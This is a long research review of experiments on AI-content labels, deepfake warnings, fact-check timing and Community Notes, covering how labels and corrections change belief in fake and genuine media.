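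The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but it changed neither support for the policy nor people's general concern about online misinformation. The researchers had expected the label to have a larger negative effect on participants who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, but the effect was smaller. The same label may therefore raise less suspicion as people become familiar with AI, although the German effect in 2025 was larger than the American one in 2023.

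### What people say they would do and what they do

The experiments so far record answers to survey questions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a paper on research methods, describes two ways to study behaviour more directly. Researchers can build a simulated feed and count participants' clicks and shares, or they can run the study on a live platform, where users may not know about it and so act naturally. On a live platform, though, researchers have little control over who sees what.

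*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure of AI content mandatory, and also reported online experiments. The dataset covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, an article from the marketing newsletter Science Says. Disclosure was associated with 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a review by the agency Sherlock Communications.

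This probably doesn't contradict the American survey, in which the AI label barely affected people's intention to like a post. If 5% of viewers like an unlabelled video, a 7.5% fall would reduce that share to about 4.6%, a change of less than 0.02 standard deviations in a yes-or-no measure. Wittenberg and colleagues' October estimate for liking had a margin of error running from −0.14 to +0.09, so a survey of that size could easily miss an effect that matters to a creator with a million viewers.

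The TikTok figure for likes may not reflect only viewers' reactions to the label, because creators decide which videos to disclose and the platform decides which ones to recommend. The 2025 comparison by Stanusch and colleagues found no significant drop on TikTok. But Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a 2026 study in which identical content drew less engagement when it carried an "AI-generated" label, so the label must have caused the drop. The drop was smaller with an "AI-enhanced" label.

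Likes are also weak evidence of belief. One viewer may skip a labelled video because she finds AI content dull, and another may like one she knows is fake. Researchers have learned about belief mostly from surveys and about behaviour mostly from platforms, and none of these studies followed the same people across both.

### The implied truth effect

A label can also affect posts that don't carry one. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand named this the implied truth effect in 2020, after experiments in which they put fact-check warnings on only some of the false headlines participants saw. Pawelczyk and colleagues restate the results on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original experiment, a warning lowered belief in the headline that carried it by 0.032 and raised belief in headlines without one by 0.011. Both effects were greater in a further experiment with larger warnings, but the rise was still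 about a third as large as the fall.

The reasoning behind the effect can be sensible even when a reader overestimates how many fakes the platform labels. Suppose she expects 20 of every 100 posts to be fake and thinks the platform labels 90% of fakes. She should then expect two fakes among the 82 unlabelled posts, or 2.4%. If the platform actually labels a third of fakes, about 13 remain among 93 unlabelled posts, or 14%.

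People seem to overestimate how reliably AI images are labeled. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on five focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Many participants assumed that platforms would find AI images with detection software, and some were surprised at how easily metadata disappears.

### Relying on AI labels to judge claims

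Höltervennhoff and colleagues then tested how AI labels affect judgements of true and false posts. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people 24 posts each, six for each combination of image (human-made or AI-generated) and claim (true or false). For example, a false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham came with an AI image, and a false claim about an unknown species in Chernobyl came with a real photograph. The control group saw no labels, a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

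The researchers predicted that labels might make people more careful about every post, make them more careful about labelled posts only, or lead them to take a label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". The results mostly fit the last prediction.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made image | No clear change | Believed more often |
| AI-generated image | Believed less often | Believed less often |

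The intended benefit was modest. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, so the label prevented roughly one false belief in six. But people also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true from false. Someone with no bias towards answering "true" or "false", judging equal numbers of true and false posts, would go from about 59% to 58% correct.

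An implied truth effect would explain the results for the human-made images, but so would distraction, if participants concentrated on spotting AI and forgot that real photographs can mislead too. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers also told participants to look for false claims and blurred the account names, which left few clues besides the label. This probably encouraged participants to rely on the label more than they would in their own feeds.

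Other experiments have also found that labels can reduce belief in true claims. Lin and Zhang found in an experiment with 433 people that AI disclosure reduced the credibility of correct science posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found that labelling AI images in political news posts lowered belief in the posts even when their claims were true.

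About 76% of participants who had seen the labels nevertheless wanted them on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers at least somewhat. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The researchers acknowledge that the question was leading, but people evidently both relied on the labels and distrusted them.

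*Unspectacular Feed*, a paper from late 2026, repeats the study's findings accurately and treats them as a reason to tell viewers more than "AI". It presents a feed in which creators mark the altered parts of an image and explain why they used AI, and viewers can keep that explanation attached when they share. In a trial, 15 viewers used the disclosures to judge trustworthiness and reported more awareness of partial edits, but they did not always trust what a picture showed when they approved of its disclosure. The trial was too small and too reliant on self-reports to show that richer labels prevent overreliance.

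Rijsbosch and colleagues list the study both among several that support labels and among several that question them. They cite the second group for several claims, including that labelling some content can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues draw that conclusion too, but their clearest evidence concerns false claims with human-made images. Their unlabelled AI images were more convincing than labelled ones, but not necessarily more convincing than they would have been on a platform with no labels.

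### Whether partial labelling makes unlabelled fakes more credible

If labels on some posts make unlabelled posts more believable, this matters most for reposts. A fake that loses its label when copied is then more believable than it would be on a platform with no labels. The person who posts it may have removed the label for this reason.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how labelling some AI images affects belief in unlabelled images. Participants saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label. Belief in the unlabelled images was 0.057 standard deviations higher in these groups than in the group that saw no labels, a difference about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect. The increase was clear for real photographs, where it does little harm. For unlabelled AI images it was about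 half as large and could have been chance, and the researchers say the study was too small to settle the question.

The much larger experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also showed that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. However, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong reported a total effect close to zero on unlabelled AI images in *It Works When It Works* (2025). They traced this to two reactions that cancelled out, as seeing labels both led people to assume that unlabelled images were authentic and made them more suspicious of images in general. Their AI labels changed what people thought about an image's origin but not whether they thought it was true.

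On this evidence the effect on unlabelled fakes is small and may be absent. The German figures allow a rough estimate of when it would outweigh the good that labels do. If c is the share of AI fakes that carry a label, the average change in their credibility is

−0.27c + 0.057(1 − c)

which is zero when c is about 17%. In the 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, as *Unspectacular Feed* reports it, 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified carried a platform label. At that rate labels would lower the average credibility of fakes by about 0.05 standard deviations. If half the labelled fakes then lost their label at a re-upload, coverage among the copies would be 16.5% and the benefit would vanish.

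The estimate is probably too pessimistic. With the smaller figure for AI images alone, the break-even point falls to about 11%. People who seldom see a label also have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence, so the unwanted effect should shrink as coverage falls. But the formula omits the false claims paired with real photographs that people in the other experiment believed more often, and on many platforms those outnumber AI fakes.

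Höltervennhoff and colleagues still favour labels, provided that platforms explain that a label describes an image's origin, not whether the claim is true. They argue that nobody has a complete remedy for misinformation, so even a small benefit may be worth having. Some of their focus group participants thought imperfect labels were better than none because they remind people that AI images exist. The suspicion Sanderson and colleagues measured gives that argument some support. Höltervennhoff and colleagues worry that platforms will treat labels as a reason to neglect other safeguards, such as removing misinformation.

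Another remedy is to label genuine content too. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to their experiment, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because a missing warning no longer looked like approval. YouTube does something similar by showing a "Captured with a camera" note when a video's Content Credentials support it. But reposting can remove that note from a genuine video as easily as it can remove a warning from a fake.

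## Experiments that warned viewers a confession was a deepfake

A label on an ordinary post modestly lowers belief in what the picture shows. A viewer can accept a label saying that a video of someone confessing to a crime is a deepfake and still think worse of that person. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they studied it in written stories long before anyone could generate video.

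### The warehouse fire

The classic experiments used a story about a warehouse fire. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 61 University of Michigan students 13 short messages from the fire investigation. According to one message, oil paint and gas cylinders were in a closet near a short circuit. Some students later read that the closet had contained neither. After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

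Students who read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that blamed the paint and gas or the carelessness of whoever stored them, compared with 3.88 among students who never read a correction. The difference could be due to chance. Yet 80% of the corrected group remembered the correction.

A third group read that the same paint and cylinders were on sale in a shop across the street. They remembered this detail equally well but gave only 1.13 such answers. Having the materials in mind was therefore not enough to produce these answers, and the false detail stuck when it explained the fire.

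In a second experiment, with 81 students, a plain correction again had almost no effect (4.14 answers, against 4.32 without one). When the correction also mentioned petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson, the figure fell to 2.60, close to the 2.10 of students who had never read about the paint. Even then, students who had read about the paint and gas still mentioned them directly about 3.3 times each, against 0.3 for those who had not.

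Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran a version of the fire story online with 78 Americans. A plain correction did significantly reduce references to the paint and gas, but the data were inconclusive on whether adding arson helped further. The paper explains that such experiments compare corrected readers with readers who saw the false claim and no correction, to measure how much of the claim's influence the correction removed, and with readers who never saw the claim, to measure how much remains. A correction can remove much of that influence and still leave a lot of it.

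### Why a correction leaves something behind

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read. Removing the cause of the fire leaves a gap in the model, and people prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one. On this account, mentioning arson helped because it filled the gap. The other explanation is that people remember both the claim and its correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails.

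Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the retrieval and mental-model accounts of the effect with 435 people. Participants read a news report in which one source made a claim and another took it back. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who was speaking before each statement, and others only afterwards. If the effect arises when people retrieve what they have read, credibility should matter even to those who learn about the sources afterwards, because they know it by the time they answer. But credibility mattered only for participants who knew it while reading. This supports the mental-model account, although the researchers also found some effects that it could not explain.

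Someone who watches an unlabelled copy of a deepfake and only later learns that AI made it is in a similar position to the late group. The comparison is loose, because a warning that a video is fake is much blunter than news that a source is a blogger, but it gives a reason to expect a label to work better before the video than after it.

Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction differ roughly tenfold. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect, a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking*, found a remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations.

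Part of the trouble may be which studies researchers average together. A later meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín found that attempts to correct false claims about science had, on average, no detectable effect. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that result. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend combining studies of correction with studies of beliefs that persist. But the two kinds of study often use different comparisons, so an average over both is hard to interpret.

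Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when people had encountered the false claim several times beforehand, or when the correction came after a delay. Both conditions would apply to someone who receives a reposted clip in three group chats before seeing a label.

### A bribe, a burger and a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, applied this line of research to deepfakes in three preregistered experiments. They filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. None of the earlier studies of deepfake warnings had a control group that did not hear what the fake said, and most used a satirical clip that participants might already have seen, so Clark and Lewandowsky made their own videos.

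In the first two experiments, Americans recruited online watched a video, staged to look secretly filmed, of a fictional local official named John Carter in a bar. According to the transcript published with Clark and Lewandowsky's preprint, *Seeing is Believing*, he says "yeah I took the money" and that the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. An actor performed the genuine version. For the deepfake, the researchers used software to replace the actor's face with another actor's. In the control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

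Some viewers first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic one, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both came with a short definition of a deepfake. After watching the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle. They also explained their answers in their own words.

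The third experiment used British participants and featured a different sort of person and offence. In the video, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, very seriously apologises to her followers for eating a burger. This time the researchers generated the deepfake with AI from a three-minute recording of the actress telling an unrelated story.

The table shows the share of participants who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

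| What participants saw | Experiment 1 (175 people, 2022) | Experiment 2 (275 people, 2023) | Experiment 3 (223 people, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | not tested | 62.5% | not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, no warning | not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine video, generic warning | not tested | 82.1% | not tested |
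| Genuine video, specific warning | not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession covered by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | not tested |

Without a warning, the deepfake was about as damaging as the genuine video. In Experiment 2, the specific warning cut the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty from 86.5% to 47.1%. Among viewers who did not hear the confession, 10.4% judged him guilty, so the warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. In Experiment 1, warned viewers also rated Carter much less suitable for public office than the control group did, so the damage was not limited to beliefs about the bribe.

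Many people relied on the video even though they accepted that it was fake. In Experiment 1, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said it was a deepfake, and 53.8% of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The same was true of 44.7% of the 47 people in Experiment 2 who said it was a deepfake after seeing either warning, and of 50.0% of the 30 in Experiment 3.

Viewers who read the generic warning were no more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but they rated Carter's guilt much lower (0.73, against 2.14 without a warning). The specific warning lowered the rating about as much, to 0.62. The table shows a larger gap between the two warnings, but with 40 and 34 people in the groups, it could easily be due to chance.

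The generic warning also lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that it makes people more cynical about video in general, and they advise against using such warnings. General warnings also give viewers little help in finding the fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told British participants that at least one of five clips of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out just the fake, and nearly half flagged more than one clip.

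### When the flagged video was real

Clark and Lewandowsky also put the specific warning on the genuine videos. In Experiment 2, it falsely identified the real Carter video as a deepfake. Viewers rated the video 0.97 on the deepfake scale after the specific warning, compared with −0.18 after the generic one. After the specific warning, 65.8% judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 89.7% with no warning.

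This effect would help the politician in RAND's example, who strips the manifest from genuine footage of himself and calls it a fabrication. If a platform's classifier mistakenly flagged the footage, about a quarter of the viewers who would have believed it might stop doing so. He would have a harder time outside the experiment, because its participants could not check the original or hear from the person who filmed it.

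The result did not repeat in Experiment 3. Viewers of the genuine Palmer video were hardly more likely to call it a deepfake after the specific warning (−0.39, against −0.60 without it), and the drop in their guilt ratings could be due to chance. This may be because Carter's video was dim and shot from an awkward angle, while Palmer spoke straight to the camera for two minutes in a bright kitchen, so viewers could see that nothing looked wrong. The experiments also took place in different countries and years, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

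Viewers also seem to have judged the fakes by what they saw in the videos. Of the people in Experiment 3 who were warned about the deepfake and called it a fake, 80% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 20% mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky think this shows that viewers did not trust the warning, which seemed to come from a social media platform.

Warnings may work less well on better deepfakes. In Experiment 3, the specific warning lowered the share of viewers who judged Palmer guilty by about 32 percentage points when the video was fake and by 4 points when it was genuine. In Experiment 2, the figures were 39 and 24 points. If the warning works partly by prompting viewers to look for flaws, it might have almost as little effect on a fake with no visible flaws as on a genuine video. The evidence is thin, because the difference in Experiment 2 could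 be due to chance, but generators have improved a great deal since 2024.

### Does relying on a known fake show a failure of reasoning?

A viewer who is unsure whether the warning is right has good reason to give the confession some weight. Suppose she thinks Carter is 90% likely to be guilty if the video is genuine and 10% likely if it is fake, figures close to the shares in Experiment 2. If *q* is how likely she thinks it is that the video is fake, her estimate of his guilt should be

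0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*

If she is 70% sure that the video is fake, her estimate is 34%, more than three times what it would be without the confession. It is therefore rational for the video to still influence her somewhat unless she trusts the warning completely.

On these figures, though, a viewer should think Carter more likely guilty than innocent only if she thinks the video is more likely genuine than fake. Around half of the people who called the video a deepfake still judged him guilty. Uncertainty could explain some of these judgments, because participants who answered "maybe yes" counted as accepting that the video was fake. A viewer may also suspect that people make fake confession videos mainly of officials who are already in trouble. If she thinks Carter is 30% likely to be guilty even if the video is fake, she can be 60% sure that it is fake and still think he is 54% likely to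 be guilty.

The fictional setting is a more serious problem. Participants judged an invented man in an invented scandal, and they knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have thought the question was about the story, just as a filmgoer can call a character guilty without believing that he exists. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this "nested fiction" may have made it unclear what the video was evidence of, and that they can't rule out task framing as part of the explanation.

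They reply that people routinely make moral judgements about characters in films, and that no participant's written explanation showed confusion about the setting. The first point seems to me to help the critics, since filmgoers judge characters by what the film shows, as these participants did. The second is better evidence, but a participant who treated the whole thing as a story without saying so would not have seemed confused either.

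Real people may be easier or harder to clear. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave participants a list of things that a fictional man named John had done, including something bad, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and later retracted the bad item. Participants fully discounted the retracted item in two of three experiments, but in the third it still counted against him. The paper also describes an experiment by Thorson in which a withdrawn allegation about a political candidate's donor kept hurting the candidate among participants from the opposing party. Many viewers of a deepfake of a real politician would also be from the opposing party.

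The groups were small. The 47.1% in Experiment 2 comes from 34 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. The researchers also excluded participants who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, which would have removed anyone who stopped listening after reading the warning. In Experiment 1 the warned group was smaller than the control group, 75 people against 100, so the exclusions may have skewed that comparison. In Experiment 2, among people who heard the confession, the specific-warning and no-warning groups were similar in size (34 to 39 people), so any distortion there was probably small. Repetition across three experiments, with a change of video and country, strengthens the evidence, but larger samples were the obvious next step.

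### A follow-up with 2,500 people

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, August 2026) reported two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Clark and Lewandowsky worked on both this paper and the earlier research, so it is not an independent replication, but it addresses some of the objections to that research.

Participants first read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, including what a witness saw, the victim's injuries and a comment from a local politician, Christian Whittaker. The control group saw only the briefing, while everyone else also watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman claimed to have seen Whittaker at the wheel. She was accusing someone who did not appear in the video, and participants could also use the briefing to reason about the case. As with the warehouse fire,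 they had an event to explain.

The warning was more explicit than the earlier one. It told viewers that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and added that "the content is likely to be false". It stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds.

By my calculation from the published statistics, the warning lowered guilt scores by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. Small banners on ordinary posts lowered belief by 0.14 to 0.34. But both times, viewers who had read the warning still thought Whittaker significantly more guilty than people who had never seen the video.

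Spearing and colleagues then tried to strengthen the warning by making the woman less believable. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to trust the foreign accent less, as earlier research had found. Participants instead found the Indian-accented version slightly more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake, and it raised guilt scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that listeners notice the flaws of an artificial voice more easily in an accent they know well. The warning worked about equally well with both accents.

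In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt scores but made the warning less effective. The warning cut scores by about 0.73 standard deviations when she was introduced as a doctor and about 0.27 when she was introduced as a socialite. The most likely reason is that viewers of the socialite already doubted the accusation, so the warning had less effect to remove. Discrediting her and warning viewers together removed only about half of the effect that the unwarned video of the doctor had.

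The voiceover also influenced people who had read the warning. They gave lower guilt scores when the woman was presented as a fraudster, by roughly 0.45 standard deviations. If the video was fake, she had never made the accusation, so her career and criminal record were irrelevant. Some viewers presumably thought the warning might be wrong, which its wording allowed. Others seem to have believed the warning and still let her background affect their scores.

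Spearing and colleagues explain the remaining influence with the mental-model account. On this account, the warning told participants to doubt the accusation but gave them no other driver to blame, so they went back to the only name they had. That would fit the warehouse fire results, where a plain correction failed and a rival cause helped. The deepfake experiments did not test the explanation directly, because no group heard of another suspect. The researchers propose trying warnings that explain how someone detected the fake or why its maker might have wanted to deceive.

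For now, a warning as prominent as the one in these experiments is close to the best a label can do. It filled the screen before the video played, and viewers could not crop it out or scroll past it.

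## Fact-checks shown after a political deepfake

People who see a deepfake in a feed rarely get a full-screen warning first. If a correction reaches them, it comes after they have watched the clip, as a news article or a note under the post. Two recent sets of experiments tested whether a fact-check can then repair the reputation of the politician shown, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Two experiments that disagree

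Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber ran experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021, which they report in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). More than 3,000 adults took part, according to Petrova's summary of the research, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Other participants watched a genuine political address.

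Some participants read tips on spotting fabricated news before the video. Right after the video, others read a fact-check that refuted its statements point by point. The researchers questioned everyone again two days later, and for the last time three days after that.

Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine addresses but still thought worse of the politicians after watching them. The fact-check lowered belief in the deepfakes further but did not improve the politicians' reputations. The tips had almost no measurable effect. Most of the harm had faded by the end of the week, whether or not the deepfakes had been corrected. Petrova gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

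*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports a much better result for fact-checking. The 2,085 participants saw deepfakes, cheapfakes and text-only fakes that linked an innocent politician to a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but the text did not. Deepfakes were no more harmful than cheapfakes. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm from the videos and sometimes eliminated it.

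### What could explain the difference

The studies don't divide cleanly by kind of scandal, because Buma's fake speech would count as a prejudice scandal, one of the three kinds Dan tested. The kind of scandal could still help explain their different results. A fact-check might work better against an alleged bribe than against an offensive speech, and an average over three scandals could hide that.

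Feelings about a politician can evidently recover after a correction, at least when they depended on believing the video. Dan measured emotions too, and the fact-check helped. Petrova, however, describes the Pelosi and Buma results as emotional damage that outlasted belief in the video. This would fit the possibility that fact-checks correct beliefs but not feelings.

That condition may be the best explanation. Viewers of the Pelosi and Buma fakes mostly doubted them before any fact-check, because the speeches contradicted everything the two politicians were known for. The harm must have come largely from something other than belief, perhaps from hearing a familiar person say something repellent, so a fact-check that lowers belief a little further can undo little of that harm. Spearing and colleagues similarly found that their warning removed much less of the damage when viewers already doubted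 the speaker. In Dan's experiment, by contrast, the videos did harm that the text did not, which suggests that viewers took them as evidence. If so, showing that the videos are false should help.

This interpretation is a guess until someone tests the same fact-check after a plausible and an implausible deepfake of the same person. Weikmann et al. point out in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers have mostly studied whether people can tell a deepfake from authentic footage, and know much less about whether misleading images change beliefs.

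Viewers' familiarity with a politician could either increase or reduce the harm from a deepfake. People who already supported Pelosi or Buma lowered their ratings most, while opponents had little room to lower theirs. A well-known politician therefore has more goodwill to lose, but also a long record that people can consider in the following days, which might partly explain why the harm faded. Clark and Lewandowsky's invented official had no such record, and many people who accepted that his confession was fake still judged him guilty.

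The form of the correction may also have mattered. A point-by-point refutation suits a false claim about the world better than a fake speech, because showing that a statement about immigrants is wrong does not show that Buma never made it. The fact-checks did lower belief in the video, so they must have conveyed to some extent that the speech was fake, but a reader could easily come away remembering the argument about immigration. Other measures have had mixed results too. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that giving people information, or prompting them to think about accuracy, only sometimes weakened a deepfake's effect, and then only somewhat.

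Because the harm fades, a deepfake is less worrying for a politician in mid-term than for a candidate just before a vote, when it has to work for only a few days. In the American experiment, people who saw the fake twice thought less of Pelosi than those who saw it once, although they found it no more believable. Reposting produces this kind of repeated exposure.

### Before, during or after

Fact-checkers usually have to work after the event. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that is a disadvantage. Across two experiments, 2,683 participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines on a four-point scale. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it beside the headline, some saw it just after rating the headline, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines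 again without tags.

Tags shown afterwards reduced misjudgements a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside. Tags shown beforehand had little effect, with misjudgements rising by 6.6% in one experiment and falling by 5.7% in the other.

The advantage of waiting is smaller for fakes than these totals suggest. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.123 points and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.081, a difference that could be due to chance. Late tags did clearly better on true headlines, which people were more likely to remember as true. Correcting a deepfake involves only a false item, so the experiment is better evidence against warning too early than against labelling the clip itself.

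Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown after a claim works like the answer to a quiz question, which people remember better if they have already guessed. Their participants had guessed just before seeing the tag. The researchers accept that the benefit could be smaller for people scrolling through a feed, who usually haven't made a guess.

These findings seem to conflict with the deepfake experiments, where warnings shown before the video clearly helped. Those experiments measured judgments of guilt in the same session, while the headline experiment tested memory a week later. The headline experiment also used a one-word tag, which is easier to forget than a screen of text. A warning before a video could therefore help viewers that day but do little a week later. Nobody appears to have tested this with video, or to have published a direct replication of the headline experiment.

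### How long a correction lasts

Later studies have mostly examined how long warnings last, with discouraging results. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* tested fake-news warnings over two weeks, including a strongly worded one shown before the headline. The warnings helped briefly, but then people's political bias returned. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) treats decay as a basic property of corrections and looks for ways to make their effects last longer. Even the successful late tags in the headline experiment had a small effect after a week, 0.123 points on a 1-to-4 scale.

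Marquart, of the University of Copenhagen, ran a two-wave experiment with 788 people, some of whom saw a genuine video falsely labelled as misinformation or disinformation. The label lowered the video's credibility for at least three days, even when it came after a delay. It did not change people's views on the policy in the video. People found the accusation of disinformation less believable than the milder accusation of misinformation.

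If the effect of a correction fades within a week or two, a clip that resurfaces a month later will reach many people who have forgotten the fact-check and others who never saw it. A correction attached to the reshared copy would reach both groups.

### How many viewers see a Community Note

Contributors to Community Notes on X write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to the public only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to get its notes shown, but few notes appear. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that X displayed 10.1% of the notes written on English-language posts between October 2022 and June 2024.

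Chuai and colleagues compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not, and estimated that displaying a note cut later reposts by 62%. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated a 46.1% reduction for posts from March to June 2023. They compared each post that had a note with a combination of other posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, and whose own proposed notes were never shown. The different study periods probably explain part of the gap, because the effect that Chuai and colleagues measured grew from about 25% in the first month to about 70% by the end.

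In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes on altered media and misleading satire were associated with especially large reductions. The reposted Harris parody would probably count as misleading satire. Notes also shortened chains in which users repost other users' reposts, which fits the idea that a note has more influence on people who get a post second-hand than on the author's own followers.

Most of the spreading happens before the note arrives. If *r* is the reduction in reposts once the note appears, and *s* is the share of all reposts that would still have been to come, the total reduction is

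R = r × s

Slaughter and colleagues found r = 46.1% and R = 11.6%, so *s* was about 25%, meaning that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the average note appeared. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two in the same way.

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
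| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Posts with notes drew an average of 2.73 million views by 48 hours after the note appeared. About 1.7 million of those came before the note, so more than 60% of the views came without a correction. These figures give only a rough idea of whether the correction reached people who saw the fake, and a few very popular posts dominate the averages.

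Chuai and colleagues found that a Community Note appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post, while the average post with a note collected half of its reposts in 6.25 hours. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) similarly found that notes took about 15.5 hours on average, while half of all retweets came in the first five. Ordinary users respond much faster. A study cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, found that 99.3% of misleading posts received a debunking reply within two hours. But replies are easy to overlook, and they stay under the post where they were written.

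Direct messages could in principle reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. Elon Musk announced in July 2026 that X would message users about Community Notes updates, though according to Hutchinson's *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (2026), X seemed to be doing this already. The messages would still arrive hours or days after people saw the clip. The headline experiment suggests that a late correction can still work, but its tags appeared only seconds after the headlines.

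*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) draws on more than 150,000 pairs of crowd-written notes and posts about misleading images and videos, up to January 2026. The median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for real videos with false captions. Raters then reached a verdict on 36% of the AI videos and 30% of the miscaptioned ones, and they were more likely to find notes on AI videos helpful. AI videos were also 1.25 times as common among the most viral posts as among all the videos in the collection, so a late first note can miss many viewers.

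Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree because AI videos still contain visible faults and because note writers can cite detection tools. Both advantages may be shrinking. They found that automatic detectors became worse at recognising AI images over time, and Grok, the AI system mentioned most often in the notes, did badly in NewsGuard's test with Sora clips.

AI systems now also write many of the notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the publication's finding that eight bots write half of them. Notes still have to wait for human raters, though, and coverage was still poor in the autumn of 2026. NewsGuard looked at X posts spreading false claims about the American midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no note and thirteen had one, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). Musk had shared at least four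 of the false claims without notes.

### Matching a note to copies

X can show a single note on many posts. When it introduced the feature for images in 2023, experienced contributors could mark a note as being about the picture, and the note would then appear on every post where X's software recognised that picture. X warned that it preferred to avoid false matches, so the software "likely won't match every image that looks like a match to you", according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. X later extended the feature to videos and named AI-generated videos among its uses, according to Social Media Today.

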